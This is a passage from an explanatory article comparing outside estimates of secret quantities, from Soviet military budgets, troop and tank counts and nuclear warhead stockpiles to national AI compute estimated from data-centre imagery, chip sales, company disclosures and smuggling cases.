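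Masliukov and Glubokov imply that the later deception began in or after 1963. But they put true spending for 1960 at 15.3 billion roubles, when the published figure was 9.3 billion. Harrison concludes that the deception must have begun some years before 1960, because so large a gap would have taken time to build up.

### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ignored the official budget and worked from what it could observe. Its "building block" method had four steps:

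1. Estimate how many tanks, missiles, soldiers and other items the Soviet Union bought or maintained each year.
2. Multiply each quantity by what the item would cost in the United States, and add up the results. This gives a total in dollars.
3. Convert each item into roubles, using a known Soviet price or an estimated ratio of rouble to dollar costs.
4. Adjust for inflation to get spending in current roubles.

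The dollar total helped the Pentagon compare the size of the two countries' military efforts. The rouble total measured the burden of defence on the Soviet economy, and it depended on prices that the Soviet government kept secret. Suppose the agency correctly counts 1,000 new tanks and prices them at 100,000 roubles each, for a total of 100 million roubles. If each tank actually costs 180,000 roubles, spending on tanks is 80 per cent higher than the estimate.

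Something like this happened in 1976. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, an account by one of the agency's former analysts, gives the figures before and after the revision:

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate, May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, billion roubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975, billion roubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Growth per year | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | less than 8% | 11–13% |

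(Spending is in 1970 prices.)

About 90 per cent of the increase came from new information about Soviet prices and costs. The CIA hardly changed its dollar estimate or its view of the size and strength of Soviet forces. The revision meant the Soviet economy was less efficient at producing weapons than the agency had thought, so the same forces imposed a heavier burden. The Department of Defense (1975) had already argued that the burden was probably 10 to 20 per cent of GNP, against the 6 to 8 per cent in past CIA studies.

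After the CIA changed its estimate, William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde accused it of adjusting its method to fit a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970 that Western intelligence had obtained. The CIA replied that its work on prices would have led to the revision anyway. Harrison describes the 50 billion as more than twice the CIA's existing estimate, but on Noren's figures it was only about 1.7 times as much. Harrison and Noren may be using different definitions or price years.

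The next large error was in the trend, as the CIA kept reporting after 1976 that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. The agency reviewed its estimates in 1982 and found that weapons purchases had been flat since 1975. Growth of 4.5 per cent a year would have raised them by 36 per cent over those seven years. Noren recalls that senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the new finding because President Reagan's own military build-up was gathering pace. The agency published the finding in 1983.

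### Estimates built from Soviet statistics

Researchers without access to secret intelligence tried to find the hidden spending in published Soviet data. Lee took the total output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what went to civilian users and treated the remainder as weapons. This method is sensitive to small mistakes. If output is 100 billion roubles and civilian deliveries are 84 billion rather than 80 billion, a difference of 5 per cent, the remainder falls by 20 per cent, from 20 billion to 16 billion. Still, the idea was sound enough to worry Soviet officials, who recognised in a 1937 document cited by Harrison that publishing too much about heavy industry could reveal arms production.

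SIPRI, like several academic researchers, based its estimate of Soviet military spending on the official budget and Soviet statistics. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, a Heritage Foundation paper that favours the CIA's approach, says SIPRI reported about $63 billion a year for 1970–73 and slightly less in the following years. The CIA's figures were $129–136 billion for 1970–73 and about $156 billion by the end of the decade. Some of the difference arose because the CIA used American prices, which make a large conscript army look expensive. In 1979 SIPRI substantially raised its figures for the whole decade, and Beaver says it gave no reason.

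### How Moscow arrived at 77.3 billion

In November 1986 the Communist Party's central committee resolved to make Soviet military activity more open. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new leader, wanted to convince the West that his country was not a threat, but nobody believed its published defence budget. The planning agency, Gosplan, objected to releasing the true figure. In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the central committee secretary for the defence industry, suggested constructing a figure instead. It would include the 20 billion roubles already published and, as a share of national output, be "not worse" than the burden in advanced capitalist countries. The Hoover Institution article takes "not worse" to mean "not lower".

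Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, opposed disclosing the military budget because he thought the true figure was embarrassingly small: "Who would believe that the USSR had such a small military budget?" Explaining it would mean revealing how cheaply Soviet factories made weapons, and foreign customers paying world prices might then demand discounts. In August 1987 the government admitted that the published budget, by then 20.2 billion roubles, covered only maintenance of the forces, military construction and pensions. It promised comparable figures within two to three years.

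On 30 May 1989, Gorbachev announced that defence spending for that year was 77.3 billion roubles. This was 8.4 per cent of national output and 3.8 times the old figure of 20.2 billion, which remained one component of the new total. Most of the addition was for weapons and research. Two months earlier, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had repeated that the forces received 3 per cent of GNP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

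Akhromeev told journalists that the new total included everything military. "And, for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending," he added, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion*. The remark is plausible, since former officials thought at most four people had ever had access to the true figure. It also suggests the government had assembled the total recently, with little time to check it.

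Western analysts doubted the figure mainly because of subsidies. If the state covers a tank factory's losses or sells it steel below cost, the defence ministry pays less than the tank costs the economy. The 77.3 billion roubles could therefore correctly record what the ministry paid and still understate the cost to the economy. The CIA concluded that the full cost for 1989 could be as high as 130–160 billion roubles, though it called the Soviet number a best effort for the time being. Dmitri Steinberg, an independent economist, consulted Soviet statisticians and former defence-industry managers in 1990 and 1991 and could not arrive at a total above 133 billion.

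Masliukov and Glubokov list further costs, including investment in arms factories and stocks for wartime production, that would add up to 15 billion roubles. They argue that most countries would leave such items out of their defence accounts too.

Beliakov's memo is another reason for doubt. The final figure met both of his conditions, so officials may have first chosen a total that foreigners would accept and then chosen the component figures to add up to it. The memo doesn't prove this, because an honest total could have met the same conditions.

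### Which estimate was right?

Which estimates look accurate depends largely on which figure is taken as true. Harrison's figures for 1980 include 48.9 billion roubles, the government's spending according to the accounting it adopted in 1989. The last column below tests the same estimates against a higher figure, about 84 billion. Steinberg's ceiling for 1989 was 1.72 times the disclosed total, and the higher figure applies that ratio to 1980.

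| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Error if the truth was 48.9 | Error if the truth was 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (high) | 107 | +119% | +27% |
| CIA | 94 | +92% | +12% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | +66% | −3% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | −0.4% | −42% |
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | −65% | −80% |

SIPRI's estimate almost exactly matched the disclosed figure, while the CIA's was nearly double it. If subsidies are included, the CIA's estimate was close and SIPRI's left out two-fifths of the spending. This second comparison is partly circular, because the figure that includes subsidies comes from Steinberg's own work. It also assumes that subsidies hid the same share of spending in 1980 as in 1989.

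SIPRI's figure is close to what the Soviet state recorded as military spending, and the CIA's may be closer to what the forces cost the economy, so both may have been roughly right about different things. The official budget was far too low by either measure. Every outside estimate in the table was much closer than the official budget to the higher figure, but only SIPRI's was closer to the disclosed figure. The other three exceeded the disclosed figure by more than the official budget fell short of it.

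In 1991 or 1992, somebody sent Peter Wiles, an economist in Britain who studied Soviet military spending, a photocopy of a 13-page report marked secret and dated 7 January 1981. The report reviews Soviet defence spending over the previous five years, and its totals are much larger than any independent estimate or official disclosure. It might have settled how much the Soviet Union spent on defence, but Wiles waited for confirmation that never came. Harrison published the findings after Wiles's death. He thinks the document is probably genuine but cannot confirm where it came from.

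### Troop numbers at the Vienna talks

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in central Europe. The West wanted each side to reduce its ground troops to about 700,000, so each side's cut depended on how many it had at the start.

The West presented its count in November 1973, putting the Pact at 925,000 ground troops and NATO at 777,000. The East gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops. The West's updated estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher, according to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981). The two sides' air force figures differed by only 17,700.

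| | Pact ground troops, 1976 | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern declaration | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Western estimate | more than 955,000 | more than 255,000 |

NATO would have had to cut about 77,000 soldiers from its 1973 total. The Pact's cut would have been fairly similar by the East's figures, but more than three times as large as NATO's by the West's. In 1978 the East accepted equal ceilings in principle, on condition that the West accepted its data. The West refused, because if the Pact started with 150,000 uncounted soldiers, it could make every promised cut and still have 850,000. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, found the two sides still deadlocked over the initial numbers and verification. The talks ended the next year without a treaty.

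Nobody can say exactly how large any Western error was, because the figures the Pact published in 1989 cover a wider area and a later date than an estimate for central Europe in 1976. Some of the gap may have come from definitions, such as whether to count soldiers who did construction or other work that NATO gave to civilians. But the East also had a motive to undercount. Christoph Bluth, who studied the Pact's archives, finds that in the talks the Pact sought to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces.

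Western counts were fallible. In 1974, seven months into the talks, a joint memorandum by the CIA (1974) and the Defense Intelligence Agency raised the estimate of Soviet tanks in central Europe by about 500. Soviet divisions had been receiving extra tanks for four or five years, and the change was almost complete, but analysts had assumed that only some divisions had the extra tanks. For example, if 20 divisions each receive 50 more tanks and analysts think only 10 have, their estimate will be 500 tanks too low even if they have identified every division correctly.

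### Three counts of the same armies

By July 1988 the Soviet position had changed. Yazov told the Pact's defence ministers that their published figures had to be truthful because the enemy already knew the real ones to within tens of thousands of men and thousands of tanks (*Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, 1988). Because he said this in private, it is better evidence of Western accuracy than public praise would have been.

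NATO published its count of both alliances in November 1988, and the Warsaw Pact responded with its own in January 1989. The table compares both counts with IISS figures from the 1988–89 edition of *The Military Balance*, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

| | Pact troops, million | NATO troops, million | Pact tanks | NATO tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
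| IISS, 1988–89 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 53,000 | 22,200 |
| NATO, November 1988 | 3.09 | 2.21 | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 3.57 | 3.66 | 59,470 | 30,690 |

The IISS estimate of the Warsaw Pact's tanks was 11 per cent below the figure the Pact later declared, and NATO's was 13 per cent below. The real errors were probably smaller, because the Pact counted tanks of every type, including light ones. A government that declares more weapons than outsiders have estimated is probably not hiding many, but the Pact also had a reason to favour high counts. Its count of NATO's tanks was nearly twice NATO's own, which helped it argue that the two sides were roughly equal.

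The troop figures are much further apart. IISS's estimate of the Pact's troops was 40 per cent lower than the Pact's own figure. IISS also thought NATO had the larger force, whereas NATO thought the Pact did. Most of the difference probably comes from how each source defined a soldier, since the Pact's total included air and naval personnel. NATO had warned that its figures might differ from others because of counting rules. General John Galvin, NATO's commander, rejected the Pact's claim of parity and called some of its numbers confusing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

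A later Soviet disclosure had the same weakness. In December 1989 a general announced that the armed forces would have 3,993,000 men on 1 January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Cut Military Budget by 8% in 1990* (1989). Although the figure is given to the nearest thousand, it cannot be used to test an estimate because he did not specify which categories he was counting.

### The 1990 data exchange and the tanks beyond the Urals

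The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited weapons instead of troops, which avoided the dispute that had stalled the Vienna talks. It covered tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each state had to declare its holdings at each site. Inspectors could then visit and count them, so a false declaration carried a risk of detection by inspectors that no earlier one had.

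In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact reported 41,580 Soviet tanks in Europe. The Soviet Union later declared about 20,700 in the treaty area. An analyst comparing the two figures might have concluded that one was false, or that the earlier Western estimates were about double the true number.

In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 aircraft. American intelligence monitored the withdrawals from Eastern Europe, and the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) judged them consistent with his commitment. Before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was signed, the army also moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the treaty did not limit them or require the Soviet Union to destroy them. This equipment had left the treaty area but remained in the army's holdings.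 The treaty's definition of a battle tank also excluded the lightest vehicles.

The move was legal, since the treaty did not bind anyone before signature, but Western governments thought it defeated its purpose. They objected more strongly to the Soviet Union reassigning three army divisions to the navy's coastal forces and claiming that their equipment was exempt. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count that equipment under its limits and pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals, including 6,000 tanks.

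The declaration could therefore be accurate for the treaty area but misleading about total Soviet strength. Inspectors could confirm that a base near Minsk held the declared number of tanks, but they had no right to count the tanks in Siberia. Much of the equipment moved there stood in the open for years, and outside analysts probably continued to list some of those tanks for decades afterwards.

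### Nuclear warheads: a secret that outsiders had nearly guessed

In May 2010 the United States announced that its military stockpile had contained 5,113 nuclear warheads on 30 September 2009. FAS had estimated 5,200 in early 2009, which was 87 too high. The United States has since released further figures, and FAS's estimates were close to those as well.

| Date of official figure | Official stockpile | FAS estimate | Error |
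|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 | 5,200 | +1.7% |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | 3,800 | +1.3% |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | 3,708 | −1.1% |

The first result is the most impressive because the government had not published a current total for decades. However, it had released stockpile figures for the early cold war, exchanged data on missiles and bombers with Moscow under arms control treaties, and announced in 2004 that it would cut the stockpile by nearly half. FAS could check its running total against each of these.

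The later tests were much easier because the stockpile hardly changed between disclosures, so a small error is weak evidence of the estimator's skill. Anyone who repeated the official September 2017 figure of 3,822 for 2020 would have been only 1.9 per cent too high. Repeating the 2020 figure for 2023 would have given an error of two warheads, whereas the FAS estimate was off by 40.

The official numbers also leave out the several thousand retired warheads that were waiting to be dismantled in 2010. Comparing 5,113 with an estimate of the total inventory would therefore produce a large gap, but only because the estimate includes these warheads.

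China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. SIPRI put it at about 600 warheads in January 2025, up from 500 a year earlier. The FAS researchers who prepare SIPRI's nuclear figures have a good record of estimating the American stockpile, but the United States has supplied far more evidence than China.

Satellite images show around 350 new missile silos in China, but not how many contain missiles. At one warhead per silo, filling all of them would take 350 warheads and filling a third would take about 117, a difference of almost 40 per cent of SIPRI's total. The Pentagon's figure for 2024 was also a little over 600, but this only weakly confirms SIPRI's estimate, because both use evidence about the same silos and missiles, and SIPRI's researchers read the Pentagon's reports. No published record rules out a future Chinese disclosure of 450 warheads, or of 800.

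### Why the counts did better than the budgets

The CIA's 1976 revision is the cleanest comparison, because the same agency was estimating both weapons counts and rouble prices for the same army. It kept its weapons counts but had to revise its prices. Tanks can be photographed, while a subsidised price appears only in the accounts of people who may not know the true cost themselves. Troop numbers fall in between, because soldiers can be counted as tanks can, but governments can disagree for 15 years over which soldiers to include.

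Past disclosures helped most where the quantity changed slowly. A single official figure keeps earlier errors from accumulating, so the estimator has to track only later changes. Analysts had no such baseline for the Soviet budget after the 1950s. The secret figure of 50 billion for 1970 might have served as one, but they could not agree whether to trust it. Inspections also help because they test a declaration directly and discourage governments from filing false ones.

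These cases probably make outside estimates look more accurate than they are. An estimate can be tested only if the government later discloses its stockpile, and governments that do so have usually also published budgets, treaty data and plans that made the estimate easier. The error of less than 2 per cent for American warheads therefore cannot serve as the margin of error for estimates of China's arsenal, and still less of North Korea's.

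Governments also choose when to disclose figures. The United States released the 5,113 figure at the opening of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where a shrinking arsenal was useful to it. The Soviet Union disclosed figures when it wanted arms control agreements, and its officials had foreign estimates available to them. The leaders who discussed the budget in 1987 cited the CIA's figure of 15 to 17 per cent of GNP, and Yazov wanted troop and tank numbers that would be credible when compared with what NATO already knew. When a government adjusts its disclosure to what outsiders will believe, a close match with their estimates is not an independent test of either.

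## Estimating a country's AI compute from open sources

Researchers can estimate AI compute from the buildings that house the chips or from chipmakers' financial accounts. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with databases on data centres, computing clusters, chip sales and chip ownership. In November 2026 its data centre database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity for computing equipment, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

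Because chips differ greatly in speed, researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that Nvidia, the largest maker, began shipping in 2022. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a chip with half that peak speed counts as 0.5 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.8.

The choice of unit can change an estimate of compute as much as the choice of exchange rate changes an estimate of a military budget. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. But the H20's high memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew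 4.6-fold in a year by a newer index that includes memory and links between chips, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### From a building to a number of chips

AI data centres are hard to hide because they need cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data centre database explains how its researchers find these features in satellite images and estimate the site's power from its cooling. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling system's size indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and its floor space.

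Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts in total. If the overhead factor for cooling, lighting and power losses is 1.25, that leaves 80 megawatts for computing (100 ÷ 1.25). If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the site can power about 57,000 chips.

Epoch AI assumes an overhead factor of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, so 100 megawatts would leave 83 or 71 megawatts, respectively, for computing. For chips that Nvidia does not make, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the server and other computing equipment, so an 800-watt chip would need about 1.4 kilowatts.

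The type of chip is often a guess, because images show the roof and not the servers. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes that a new site holds the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. To show how much the chip type matters, the table takes the computing power per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's figures for two American sites and a Huawei site in China, and applies each value to the same 80 megawatts.

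| Basis | Chips | H100e per megawatt | H100e in 80 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Nvidia | 1,175 | 94,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Trainium2 | 789 | 63,000 |
| Example above | Nvidia H100 | 714 | 57,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | Ascend 910B and 910C | 476 | 38,000 |

The highest result is about 2.5 times the lowest, although the electricity supply is the same. Guessing the wrong generation of Nvidia chip also causes a large error. A B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, counts as about 2.5 H100e. At Colossus 2's ratio it would use about 2.1 kilowatts, so 80 megawatts would power about 38,000 of them. An analyst who assumed the site held H100s would overestimate the number of chips by half and underestimate their computing power by about 40 per cent.

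### Errors at a single site

Local permits allow some checks on the cooling model. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Epoch obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, including this one, and its estimate was nearly perfect in both. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118 per cent of that value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it on the reference data. Further analysis by Epoch suggests that an estimate of the power supply for computing is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent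 of the time. For an estimate of 80 megawatts, the range is 57 to 112.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database gives an uncertainty factor of 1.5 for the number of chips, at the same 80 per cent confidence. The estimate of 57,000 chips would have a range of about 38,000 to 86,000.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not cover them, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

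Permits and company statements help where images are unclear. American air quality permits usually list a site's backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had power figures from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

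Trackers can reach different results for the same campus. Epoch found that New Carlisle would be the first campus to reach 1 gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders cannot easily find out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method, but without detailed instructions for analysing satellite images.

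### How much of the world the site data cover

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, compiled a dataset of large AI computing clusters. Epoch's clusters database grew out of that work and now has over 500 entries. As of June 2026, it covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the combined performance of the world's AI clusters, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website.

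The newer data centre database began in November 2025 with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and its coverage has since tripled:

| Date | Sites | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 96 | 46% |

(The 15 per cent is Epoch's figure as quoted on the social network Poliverso. The September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.)

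The 46 per cent is itself an estimate, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI gets it by comparing the compute at the sites it covers with its estimate of all the chips sold. Scaling the site total up to the whole world means multiplying it by 2.2 at the central estimate, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 across the interval.

The database is more likely to miss some kinds of sites than others. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where local governments put many permits online, and data centres of less than 100 megawatts are easy to overlook. A 2026 analysis of AI trade by Federal Reserve staff used Epoch's data but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

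### From chip sales to owners and countries

Estimates based on chip supply can include chips that no satellite has found. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's quarterly revenue from computing products among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, $10 billion of revenue from Blackwell chips at $33,000 to $42,000 each would mean 238,000 to 303,000 chips.

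Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. About 65 per cent of that, or $13 billion, was for custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. Epoch estimates what each chip model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin to get a price. The $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips at $4,100 each, but only 1 million of the newer TPUv7 at $12,000 each. The result therefore depends heavily on the mix of models, which Epoch estimates largely from conversations with experts.

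Epoch AI estimates that the makers it covers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to about 20 million. It thinks the makers it omits account for less than 10 per cent of the world's stock. As a further check, its *Methodology* for chip components estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity each designer uses.

The next step is to divide the chips among owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent at the end of 2025. This step can introduce errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent, until they corrected it in April.

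An owner's nationality does not show where its chips are or who uses them. If an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would attribute the chips to the American company. Chips may also come into use months after they are sold, because Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers.

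In October 2026 Epoch AI released an estimate of where chips end up, based on customs records and domestic production. By this estimate, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips that China made itself.

The site and supply routes are not fully independent. Epoch AI uses ownership data to guess the chips at a site, and it uses sites to estimate what some companies own. Epoch AI says it relies only on ownership data that does not come from the same sites. Agreement between the two routes is still most convincing where a permit or company statement supports the site figure.

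### What Nvidia and Amazon disclosed

Two companies have released figures that can be used to test these estimates. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China by October 2025. The table compares his figures with those from the model Epoch AI describes.

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
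| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

The Blackwell figure is the better test, because Epoch had already adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Huang put the number of Blackwells at 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. Anyone who missed this would have thought Epoch's estimate was less than half the true number.

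Epoch did much worse on Amazon's Trainium2. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of these chips, about 1.8 times the figure of just over 1.4 million that Amazon gave on 5 February. Epoch now uses Amazon's figure.

The main weakness in Epoch AI's estimate was probably the step from the sites it could see to the total number of Trainium2 chips. Epoch estimated that two large sites built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.03 million of these chips at the end of 2025, but it had to guess what share of the total that was. A later version of the calculation assumes that the sites held 70 to 85 per cent of the chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. Multiplying the middle values gives a share of about 58 per cent, and so a total of 1.8 million. Epoch's full model gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.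 If the site estimates were right, Amazon's figure implies that the two sites held about 74 per cent of all Trainium2 chips.

### A total for China

Estimates for China are much less certain, because few of its companies disclose as much as Nvidia does and some of its chips arrive illegally. ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify:

| Source of compute | H100e, central estimate | 90% range |
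|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The largest item is rented capacity on chips outside China. Leaving it out lowers the total to about 1.8 million, a change of more than a third. Whether to include it is a question of definition, like whether to count paramilitary police in a defence budget. It is also the item ChinaTalk knows least about. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

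In a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so the match is better evidence than the agreement between SIPRI and IISS on China's military budget, because both institutes started from the same official figures. But the ranges are so wide that the two central estimates could match by chance. ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is within an order of magnitude of the truth.

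Such totals also go out of date quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A change in American policy could change China's stock even faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States allows China to buy 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that purchase alone would exceed ChinaTalk's entire estimate.

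### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, does not publish its output, so Epoch AI combines estimates by outside analysts. It puts Huawei's 2025 production at about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips. Epoch suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, since many of Huawei's contained foreign parts. ChinaTalk's figure for Huawei uses Epoch's data, so it is not an independent check.

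For 2026 Epoch AI used the supply of memory, the part that Huawei finds hardest to get. It estimated how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 with Huawei's remaining stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory and what it smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory

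The total is 1.5 million chips, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. They amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Even so, they would roughly double the stock of Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's table within a year.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, discloses much more because it is listed on the stock market. In its annual report, it reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from revenue that about 7,200 of these were small, cheap chips, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. With 25,000 from 2024, the two-year total is about 135,000. ChinaTalk's figure is 170,000, which may include older models or later sales. At 0.26 H100e per chip, the difference is only about 9,000 H100e.

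### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

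One estimate starts with chips that smugglers allegedly diverted on the way to legitimate buyers. The cases described in indictments and press investigations add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of this total. In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment suggests that at least half of these reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may or may not be in China.

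Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has detected. If the 282,000 were all real, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. Epoch's main text uses that range of rates, though one of its notes gives an upper limit of 60 per cent. After discounting for allegations that may prove false, Epoch arrives at a central estimate of 530,000.

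The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The central estimate for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates, and all three overlap:

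| | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100e, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement is weaker than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on the same work. CNAS (2025) drew on evidence such as 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

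A single new case can change the estimates. ChinaTalk raised its central figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips in only six months of government records and thinks it almost certainly undercounted them, so more cases may follow.

Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal possible smuggling even when no one has been caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. As with the UN's arms register, such a mismatch can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third port.

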